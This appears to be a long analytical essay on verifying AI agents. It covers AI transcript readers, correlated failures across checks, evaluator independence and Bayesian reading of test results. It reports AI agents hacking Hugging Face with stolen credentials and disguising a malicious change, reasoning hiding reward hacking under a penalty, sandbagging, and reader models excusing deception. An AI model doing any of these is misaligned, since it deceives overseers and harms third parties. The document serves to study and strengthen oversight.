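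Google caught the problem by comparing the reasoning with the solutions. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This comparison gives stronger evidence about the cause than there is in either ChatGPT case, although it comes from a single small run. The silent share may also be an underestimate, because a hack that left no trace in either the reasoning or the solution would not be counted.

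In this run, the model's reasoning became a less reliable record of what the model did once that reasoning affected the reward. Developers may therefore want to keep a check out of training.

The change developed within one training run, and Google measured it later by analysing the existing data. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident, in which a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed a smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning. This exposure makes the models' reasoning weaker evidence of good behaviour, though it does not prove that they learned to hide anything.

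### AI readers and the Hugging Face investigation

All three faults showed up in outputs that somebody eventually examined. When there are too many outputs for people to read, developers use AI models to read them, and these models can make the same errors as the agents they examine.

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they delegated most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages.

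GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an internal OpenAI model ran nearly all the others. The readers and the agents they read therefore came from one developer and were sometimes the same model, which makes inherited errors likely.

Some of the readers' mistakes were ordinary, and the investigators took a while to notice them. One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

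More worryingly, readers often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The reader's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR then had a second reader review the episode. The second reader suggested that the first may have overstated the concern, because the attacking agent had approval from other agents on their message board.

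The second reader was even more lenient than the first. METR found no specific evidence that either reader meant to mislead, but it could not rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted. METR also could not correct for the bias by assuming the truth was always worse than the readers reported, because it suspected them both of being too charitable about deception and of exaggerating how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

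The investigators could check answers to narrow factual questions against outside data. For example, they used 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI to test their method for reconstructing when agents acted. But to check whether a summary was too charitable, someone had to read the transcript with enough context to understand it. METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors, but that people could not have covered the material in the time available.

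### How often AI readers are right

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested whether several models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, could find the misbehaviour that people had labelled in a METR dataset of agent transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 5% on benign transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

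They conclude that AI readers are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, and a reader has the error rates above.

- It catches 80 cases and misses 20.
- It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent transcripts, so only 14% of its 575 flags are correct.
- A developer who knows both error rates can still recover the true frequency: $(0.0575 - 0.05)/(0.8 - 0.05) = 1\%$.

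Sumyk and Kosovan applied the same kind of correction to rewards, and it has the same weakness here. If the false-alarm rate on these transcripts is 4% but the developer still assumes 5%, the reader flags only 476 of them and the developer estimates a sandbagging rate of −0.3%, which is impossible. If sandbagging occurred in 20% of transcripts, the same mistake would give an estimate of 18.9%, which is close enough for most purposes. The method therefore works for common behaviour but not for behaviour much rarer than the reader's false alarms.

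The detection rates may also be higher than they would be for real incidents. Most of the sandbagging transcripts came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their tasks, so they may differ from natural cases. Any misbehaviour that the human labellers overlooked counts as innocent in the results. The readers' task was also simpler than METR's, because they judged transcripts against set categories and did not have to reconstruct events across more than a thousand transcripts.

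Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model audits models from its own company fairly. This question matters most when the two models make the same errors, and METR's two readers of the same episode are a reason to take it seriously.

### Why known cases do not give a rate

One documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. The GPT-4o update shows that a commercial model can pass its developer's launch checks with a fault that its reward probably encouraged. The goblin incident shows that a reward for one setting can change behaviour in others. Neither incident involved a planted fault or an artificial task.

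A single incident can show that a check worked once, but not how well it works in general. OpenAI's expert testers were right to be uneasy about the April update, but OpenAI does not report how often testers are uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they object to most updates, their objection to this one was weak evidence of a problem.

The number of published cases depends on more than the number of faults. If $N$ faults occur, developers catch a share $c$ of them, and a share $d$ of those caught becomes public, then the expected number of known cases is

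$$N \times c \times d.$$

Four faults would produce two known cases on average if half of all faults are caught and published, and so would 200 faults if only 1% are. It is impossible to tell from the two cases alone which of these is true.

The share of incidents that developers catch depends on how hard they look. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi cites an Anthropic evaluation in which AI models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records. This was a containment failure and involved no shared error, but it shows how one company's incident can lead another to discover its own. Reports may therefore cluster because developers have started searching, even if faults occur as often as before.

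Developers also need a suitable measure. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for that ability did not yet exist.

Publishing details of incidents is largely voluntary. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish so much detail about the Hugging Face attack. METR took no payment for its investigation, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced decisions about drafting and redaction.

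These filters affect which kinds of fault become known, as well as how many. Flattery is obvious to the people who receive it, and "goblin" is a rare word that anyone can count. If an evaluator taught a model to be slightly too confident about drug interactions, users would have little reason to complain and developers would have no odd word to search for. The known cases are therefore probably easier to notice than the typical shared error.

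The known faults are probably also quicker to find than those still undetected. The GPT-4o fault took days to detect and the goblin fault took months, but a fault that takes five years to detect could not yet appear among cases from 2025 and 2026, so an average over known cases would understate how long such faults last.

Calculating a failure rate requires counting all the systems that could have had the fault, including those nobody suspected. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year and withdrew one of them, the April update. One known failure in five does not establish a failure rate of 20%, because the other four could have had faults that nobody complained about. To estimate the rate, developers would have to choose updates at random and compare their outputs with an anchor.

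## Building verification layers that fail independently

To catch a shared error before release, a developer needs checks that don't all miss the same faults. Engineers of safety-critical software faced a similar problem decades before language models. One answer was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and acts on the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

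### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 programs to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted each program once it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

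The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed on all of those tests too. If the two programs had failed independently, their failures would probably never have coincided.

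About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. They also suggest that the faults that survive testing tend to be common ones, because testing removes unusual mistakes more easily. Training against an evaluator could have a similar effect, because it removes the faults that the evaluator catches and leaves the rest.

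The programmers were students and the programs were short, so the figures may not carry over to industrial software. But the student with the most experience in this kind of programming also made several of the common mistakes. Some advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and its designers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Redundancy still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

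### Faults that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why separate work doesn't produce independent failures. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a program fails on input $x$, if it is drawn at random from all the programs that programmers might write. Two programs drawn separately both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

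$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \mathbb{E}[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the rate at which both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. Even if the teams never communicated, when one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

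Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend this to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the pair does better than two independent programs would.

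The same formula applies to checks, with $\theta_A(i)$ as the probability that check A misses fault $i$. Suppose one fault in ten is hard for checks of kind A, which miss it half the time and miss other faults 1% of the time. A single check then misses 5.9% of faults, and two independent checks with that rate would both miss 0.35%. Checks of kind B have the same miss rates, but a different tenth of the faults is hard for them. Now suppose an agent is trained against a check of kind A until half of the agent's faults are hard for A, while the rest keep their original proportions.

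| Second check | Both miss, before training | Both miss, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Another of kind A | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| One of kind B | 0.11% | 0.28% |

Training the agent against one check of kind A also weakens the second check of kind A, even though the agent never encountered it. The check of kind B keeps most of its value as long as nobody trains the agent against it too.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied this model to an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters had planted eight faults in each of two programs, which 27 people checked by reading the code and 36 by running tests. Fifteen percent of the readers and 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

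From these results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what share of faults a pair of people would miss. Two readers would miss 24.4% and two testers 30.6%. A reader paired with a tester would miss 18.9%, slightly less than the 20.6% that independence would predict. The calculation assumes that two people looking for the same fault succeed or fail independently. In one of the two programs the covariance was slightly positive, so even methods as different as reading and testing don't guarantee a negative covariance.

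### Five properties that help checks fail separately

A check can use information that other checks lack. Running a program shows what it does, regardless of anyone's opinion of the code. A formal proof can show that the program meets a specification on every input, and a record of outcomes can show whether users had to undo a change. Two language models that only read the code have the same information, even if they come from competing companies. Tests written by the agent being checked aren't a separate source either, because if the agent misunderstood the request, its tests can repeat the misunderstanding. Similarly, a proof won't catch a mistake in the specification itself.

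The check can also have a different origin. When Eisenstein and colleagues averaged five reward models, the selected answers were better if each model had its own pretraining run. But small differences in origin may not help much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce shared failures. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment in which one person wrote all three specifications, each in a different language, and call its independence merely syntactic. The two judges with the most correlated errors in Kohli's panel came from different companies.

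Checks may work by different mechanisms, as reading and testing do. For an AI model, one check could examine its outputs and another its internal activations. This doesn't guarantee independence. Gorbett and colleagues studied probes of models' activations and found that the probes' errors were as correlated as the errors in the models' answers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes assessments in which outside parties test a developer's safety claims with methods they choose themselves. Such assessments add a new mechanism only if those methods differ from the developer's.

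A check is also more likely to fail independently if nobody has used it in training or to choose between models. Knight and Leveson gave every program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The user trial of GPT-4o lacked this independence because it counted the same kind of rating that the reward was based on. Using a check to choose between models can weaken it even if it is never used in training. If a check catches a fault 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten faulty versions will pass.

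Finally, the people who run the check can have separate incentives. An outside evaluator with a guaranteed right to publish has less reason to overlook a fault than the team whose product launch depends on the result, but one who hopes for a job at the company may not be much more independent than that team.

### Who pays the evaluators, and who hires them

In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter about what independence requires, with more than 100 signatories. Frontier AI companies had called for outside evaluators to work inside them. The forum argues that the companies should not own or govern these evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. It also calls for several evaluators with differing viewpoints, protection from retaliation,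 and funding that continues after unflattering results.

OpenAI announced its first four such assessors that November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, the research organisation Transluce, will examine how well OpenAI's own evaluations detect deception and reward hacking, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will therefore check one of the company's verification layers. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). But the access appears much more restricted than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

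Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the forum's members are too close to the industry. Wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. A follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), finds gaps in the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1. The standard includes a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but no specific question about recent jobs or pending offers. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR assessed the company, and the correct answer on the form was still "No". By comparison, the journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

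Bak-Coleman documents ties but does not show that any of them changed a finding. METR disclosed the details of its own case, so readers could take it into account. However, METR acknowledged that concern about future access, one of the pressures Bak-Coleman describes, influenced its report on the Hugging Face attack. METR worked unpaid, so a rule about payment would not have removed that pressure.

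Shared careers and funders may also lead evaluators to make the same errors without any improper motive. People from one small field may consider the same faults unlikely and not look for them, much as the 27 programmers overlooked the same cases. The forum's condition about differing viewpoints helps only if the evaluators actually differ. The forum's conditions are a reasonable minimum against direct control by the companies, but Bak-Coleman is right that they leave indirect influence in place. A period for disclosing past jobs and job offers would reduce that influence. A developer could also include at least one check that a sceptical outsider can rerun. The dispute is also about who sets the rules, since Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

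### Seven alignment techniques and their common weaknesses

Developers combine methods for making a model safe as well as methods for checking it. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together 10% of the time. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use this calculation to argue that developers should ask which failure conditions their techniques have in common. They compare seven techniques:

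- RLHF trains a model on human judgements of its answers.
- RLAIF uses another AI's judgements, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor.
- Debate has two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
- Representation engineering alters the activations linked to concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals.
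- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined work.

In the table, "yes" means that the technique may fail under the condition.

| Technique | Safety costs too much | Very high or sudden capability | Early deceptive alignment | AIs collude | Emergent misalignment | Checking as hard as doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
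| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

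(Early deceptive alignment means that a model begins pretending to share its developers' goals early in training. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code.)

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation fit most easily into current training, but they share five failure conditions, so adding the other two to RLHF gives little extra protection if one of those conditions holds. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, though they say it is an open question whether debate works in practice. Scientist AI avoids most of the conditions, but they expect it to be much less capable than conventionally trained models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason not to use it.

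The entries are two researchers' judgements, from an analysis they call exploratory, and some are debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the researchers write that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. A "yes" also doesn't show how often a technique fails, and two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may fail on different occasions. A developer can draw up a similar table for verification layers and then replace the guesses with measured miss rates.

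### A procedure for a coding assistant

Suppose a company has trained an assistant to read bug reports and write patches, with a language model as the judge. Before release, the company could test its checks as follows.

1. State the target. A good patch removes the reported bug, leaves other behaviour unchanged, opens no security hole and doesn't tamper with the tests. The assistant must also describe the change accurately. It helps to have two people write this statement separately and compare their versions, because the later checks won't look for a fault that the target allows.
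2. Sample the assistant's own patches. The company takes 2,000 at random from real requests, using the version it intends to release. An older benchmark could miss the faults that the assistant acquired in training.
3. Choose two anchors with different mechanisms. One is a set of hidden tests, which engineers write from the bug report without seeing the patch. The other is a careful review by an engineer who doesn't know the test results. The two-anchor calculation requires their errors to be independent, but an ambiguous bug report could mislead both. The reviewer should therefore ask the person who reported the bug what they meant.
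4. Plant faults. Engineers insert 200 known faults into correct patches, covering every part of the target, and run each layer on all of them. They record the results fault by fault, because totals for each layer don't show how often the layers miss the same fault.
5. Review some unanimous passes. Engineers examine a random share of the patches that every layer accepted. They shouldn't know which patches these are, so the company mixes in rejected patches and planted faults.
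6. Retire any layer that the assistant has been trained against.

The company also needs a rule for when layers disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. The company could similarly hold back any patch that one layer rejects. This rule can't stop a bad patch that both layers accept, which is why the procedure includes the fifth step.

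The following numbers are invented. The first table shows how the judge and the hidden tests did on the planted faults.

| Outcome for 200 planted faults | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge misses the fault | 60 | 30% |
| Tests miss the fault | 40 | 20% |
| Both miss it | 24 | 12% |
| Both would miss it if independent | 12 | 6% |

Faults escape both layers twice as often as they would if the layers failed independently. The true joint miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. Even if no fault had escaped both layers, a test with 200 planted faults could only have shown that the joint miss rate was probably below 1.5%. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments can't justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems.

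Suppose the layers then check 2,000 real patches, reject 300, all of them faulty, and accept 1,700. If the layers catch 88% of the assistant's faults, as they did with the planted ones, about 41 faulty patches remain among those accepted. Engineers review 150 of the accepted patches. They missed a quarter of the planted faults mixed into their work, so they should find about three faulty patches.

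Suppose the engineers find 12 faulty patches. After allowing for the faults they miss, about 181 of the accepted patches are faulty. The two layers together missed 38% of the assistant's faults, three times the rate for planted ones. The assistant may have learned to make mistakes that the judge accepts, or the engineers may have planted faults that were too easy to catch. Repeating the exercise on the model from before training would help distinguish these explanations. If the gap appears only after training, the training probably caused it.

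The planted faults should vary within each type as well as between types. In the railway experiment, Littlewood and colleagues also grouped the faults into two classes and treated all faults in a class as equally hard to find. This lowered the estimated miss rate for two readers from 24.4% to 20.7%, because it hid the differences between faults in the same class. Miss rates recorded for each fault can later go into a Bayesian calculation that combines the layers' verdicts.

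When to retire a layer depends on how much independence it has lost. It has clearly lost its independence if its verdicts enter the reward. It also loses some if the company uses it to choose between versions of the assistant, or if engineers repeatedly retrain the assistant to fix the failures the layer finds. Popov and Littlewood's *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a similar problem in conventional software, where testing makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A retired layer can still be useful in training, but for the final check the company needs new hidden tests that nobody has used to improve the assistant, and it must measure their miss rates again.

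### What the human labels cost

Most of the expense is skilled human work, which recurs because each new round of training can change the assistant's faults. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous outside assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. A company might hope to save money by having a model judge label most of the patches and using a few human labels to correct the judge's bias.

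*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no correction to the judge's scores can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. The company has cheap verdicts on a very large number of answers and human labels for a few. It uses the labelled answers to estimate how far the verdicts differ from the truth, then corrects the average verdict. For the same precision, the best correction of this kind needs a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts and truth. Let the agent be right on a share $a$ of the answers, at least half, and let the judge's verdicts be wrong just as often as the agent's answers. The correlation is then highest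 if the judge wrongly rejects some good answers but never accepts a bad one, in which case

$$\rho^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{2a}.$$

If the agent is right 80% of the time, the saving is at most 37.5%, and it approaches 50% only as the agent's accuracy approaches 100%. If the judge's only errors are accepting wrong answers, it accepts everything and saves nothing.

An evaluator therefore saves far fewer labels when it shares the agent's errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, training raised the share of wrong answers that the evaluator accepts from 10% to 90%. As a result, the share of labels saved falls from about 86% to 8%, even though the evaluator is still slightly more accurate than the agent.

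Code now costs much less to produce than to verify. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of creating programs, and that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program from one specification. A coding assistant could write three versions of every patch and compare them. But versions from one model are likely to fail on the same hard cases, so a company would often gain more by spending the money on a different kind of check. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if several checks are equally effective for the same effort, both when used once and when repeated, the best strategy is to divide the effort among them as evenly as possible. The result doesn't apply if one check is much better than the others, and in that case using the better check twice can be the better choice.

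### Tasks with no anchor

Some work has no tests to run and no reviewer who can reliably recognise a fault. A company that asks an agent for a ten-year business strategy can't yet observe the outcome, and its best experts may disagree. The company can still check parts of the answer, such as the arithmetic and the sources, but this leaves the judgement that connects those parts untested.

A verification layer can test an evaluator on pairs of answers whose correct comparison is known, such as the equally good pairs that Xu and colleagues gave their judges or the opposite claims that Gorbett and colleagues used. These tests find only biases that somebody thought to test for and errors that produce contradictions.

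Engineers can also still plant faults. If an engineer reverses a crucial inference in an expert's plan, they know the altered version contains a fault, even without knowing how good the original was. Testing the layers on these plans measures how often they miss such alterations, but the agent's own mistakes may be harder to detect.

The company could record the agent's predictions and score them when the outcomes arrive. By then the company may have replaced the agent several times, so the scores would apply to an older policy. It could score short-term predictions sooner, but success with them doesn't show that the agent's long-term advice is sound.

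None of these methods can replace having someone review the answers that every layer accepted, and that reviewer must be able to recognise a bad one. Without that review, the company doesn't know the joint miss rate and can't assume that it is low. It can limit the damage by giving the agent only reversible decisions and requiring a separate human decision before any irreversible step.

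## How far each kind of evidence should move a belief in alignment

A passed test supports alignment only as far as a silently misaligned agent would have been likely to fail it. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If the belief is expressed as odds, the probability of misalignment divided by the probability of alignment, then

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}.$$

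When an agent passes a test, the odds that it is misaligned should be multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a misaligned agent passes divided by the probability that an aligned agent passes. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold, while a ratio near 1 barely changes them, however difficult the test looked.

### Three passed layers

Suppose developers start with a 20% probability that their agent is misaligned, or odds of 0.25. They have three verification layers, each of which misses 30% of misaligned agents and never fails an aligned one. The first pass multiplies the odds by 0.3, which lowers the probability to 7%. How much the next two passes lower it depends on whether the layers miss the same agents.

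If the misses are independent, a misaligned agent passes all three layers with probability $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, and the probability of misalignment falls to 0.7%. The probability stays at 7% if the misses coincide, because the second and third passes then add no evidence.

An intermediate case is that one misaligned agent in ten is invisible to every layer. Each layer must then miss 22% of the other nine-tenths to reach its 30% total. If those misses are independent,

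$$P(\text{three passes}\mid\text{misaligned}) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.222^3 \approx 0.11,$$

and the probability of misalignment is 2.7%.

| Layers passed | Misses independent | Misses coincide | One in ten invisible to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 7.0% | 2.4% |

In the last column, adding more layers of the same kind cannot bring the probability below 2.4%, because the invisible tenth passes them all. Getting below that requires a layer that catches some of those agents.

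Every layer has a 30% miss rate in all three columns, so developers can't tell which column applies by testing layers one at a time. They need joint miss rates, which the procedure with planted faults and reviewed passes is meant to measure.

### Common causes in reliability engineering

Engineers who design shutdown systems for chemical plants and reactors face the same limit. They most often calculate it with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the model treats a share $\beta$ of a component's failures as disabling all the redundant components together, and the rest as independent.

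For two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown, the average probability that neither works when needed is about

$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate at which one sensor fails undetected and $\tau$ the time between inspections. With $\lambda\tau = 0.02$ and $\beta = 10\%$, the independent term is 0.0001 and the common-cause term 0.001, so shared failures account for about 90% of the remaining risk. Using three sensors and requiring two to agree changes the first term but not the second.

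In the three-layer example, 10% of misaligned agents are invisible and each layer misses 30%, so $\beta$ is one third. That is high by engineering standards. A checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives 1% to 10% for sensors, and one that Humphreys proposed in 1987 gives 0.1% to 30%. Both depend on expert judgement, and Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that the IEC checklist's scores seem arbitrary.

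Beta-factor values from engineering may be too low for layers made of language models. In Kohli's panel, each judge was wrong on about a third of the items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, so the whole panel shared roughly 16% of a typical judge's errors. This result comes from one panel on one task, which involved judging sentence pairs rather than misaligned agents. The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause disables every component, while a shared error may affect only some layers.

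### A safety argument with two legs

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) studied how much a second argument adds to a first. The claim in their model is that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. One argument is a long run of tests without a failure, with an "oracle" judging whether each result is correct. The other is a formal proof that the program meets its specification.

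Each leg relies on an assumption that can be false. The oracle may be wrong, in which case it passes everything under the model's pessimistic assumption. The specification may also be wrong, in which case any program passes the proof. One misunderstanding of what the program should do could cause both mistakes.

In a favourable case, each line of evidence alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. Multiplying the two doubts, as if the lines of evidence were independent, would have given 1.4%.

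In a second case, the remaining doubt differed more than 400-fold depending on which mistakes were assumed to occur together. The specification had a 20% chance of being wrong, the program had passed 4,602 tests, and the proof had succeeded. With this same evidence, the remaining doubt was 0.022% if the oracle was right whenever the specification was wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle was always wrong in those cases too.

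Good results can even lower confidence. In one example, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. The expert expected a sound program to fail about once in 2,500 demands, a rate that satisfies the claim but should have produced about seven failures in that many tests. Seeing none raised the probability of a blind oracle from 0.6% to 47%. A blind oracle in turn made a wrong specification, and therefore a bad program, more likely.

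A record with no mistakes can be evidence that the grader is missing them. If even a well-aligned agent makes an ordinary mistake on 1% of tasks, a working grader would report no mistakes in 1,000 tasks only about four times in 100,000. After seeing such a record, developers who had thought there was a 1% chance that their grader was blind to these mistakes should raise that estimate to above 99%.

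In another example, adding a successful proof to successful tests lowered confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%, although the proof alone would have raised it. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the values behind this example seem unlikely to be realistic. They also prove that failure-free testing can never lower confidence in the stronger claim that a program never fails. Likewise, a pass in the three-layer example can't count against alignment, because the layers never fail an aligned agent, though it may provide no evidence for it.

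### What zero failures prove

Developers often report that an agent showed no failures in some number of tests. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a particular complication can conclude that its risk is below about 3%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench collection, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%.

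This limit applies to failures that the grader recognises. According to *Noisy but Valid* (2026), a grader that flags a share $t$ of failures and a share $w$ of good outputs turns a true failure rate $p$ into an observed rate of $w + (t-w)p$. Without false alarms this is $tp$, so the limit becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{nt}.$$

After 1,000 clean results, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.4% if the grader catches 80% of failures and 3% if it catches 10%. *aipsy-judge* (2026) tested open models as judges of whether chatbots respond safely to people in psychological distress, and three of them caught only 2%, 0% and 0% of the safety failures. With the first of these as the grader, the limit after 1,000 clean results would be 15%, and with either of the others there would be no limit.

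Developers need to measure $t$ on the trained agent's own outputs. In the worked example with 1,000 answers, the evaluator caught 90% of wrong answers before training and 10% afterwards, so finding no errors would be nine times weaker evidence after training.

The number of tests can also overstate the evidence. If 1,000 prompts are variations on 40 templates, with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, they provide about as much information as 294 independent prompts. This correction uses the same form of equation as the one for the effective number of judges. Kaur adds that an expert who tries a hundred attacks, adjusting each based on the last one, has run one trial.

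Finally, the limit covers only the distribution the tests sample. If an agent fails only on requests in Welsh, 10,000 clean tests in English put no upper bound on its failure rate in Welsh. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled real users' queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

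A clean record can be much weaker evidence against misalignment when failures are rare. If a misaligned agent fails on 1% of prompts and an aligned one on 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts lowers the probability of misalignment from the 20% prior to 2%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the misaligned agent still fails twice as often, but the same run lowers the probability only to 16%.

A test that better separates misaligned agents from aligned ones provides more evidence than a longer test. If an attack draws bad behaviour from 90% of misaligned agents and 10% of aligned ones, a failed attack reduces the odds of misalignment by a factor of nine. If the attack also works on 85% of aligned agents, a failure reduces those odds by only a third. Kaur therefore recommends trying each procedure on a model known to have the fault, and reports that almost no laboratory publishes how often its procedures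 succeed in such trials.

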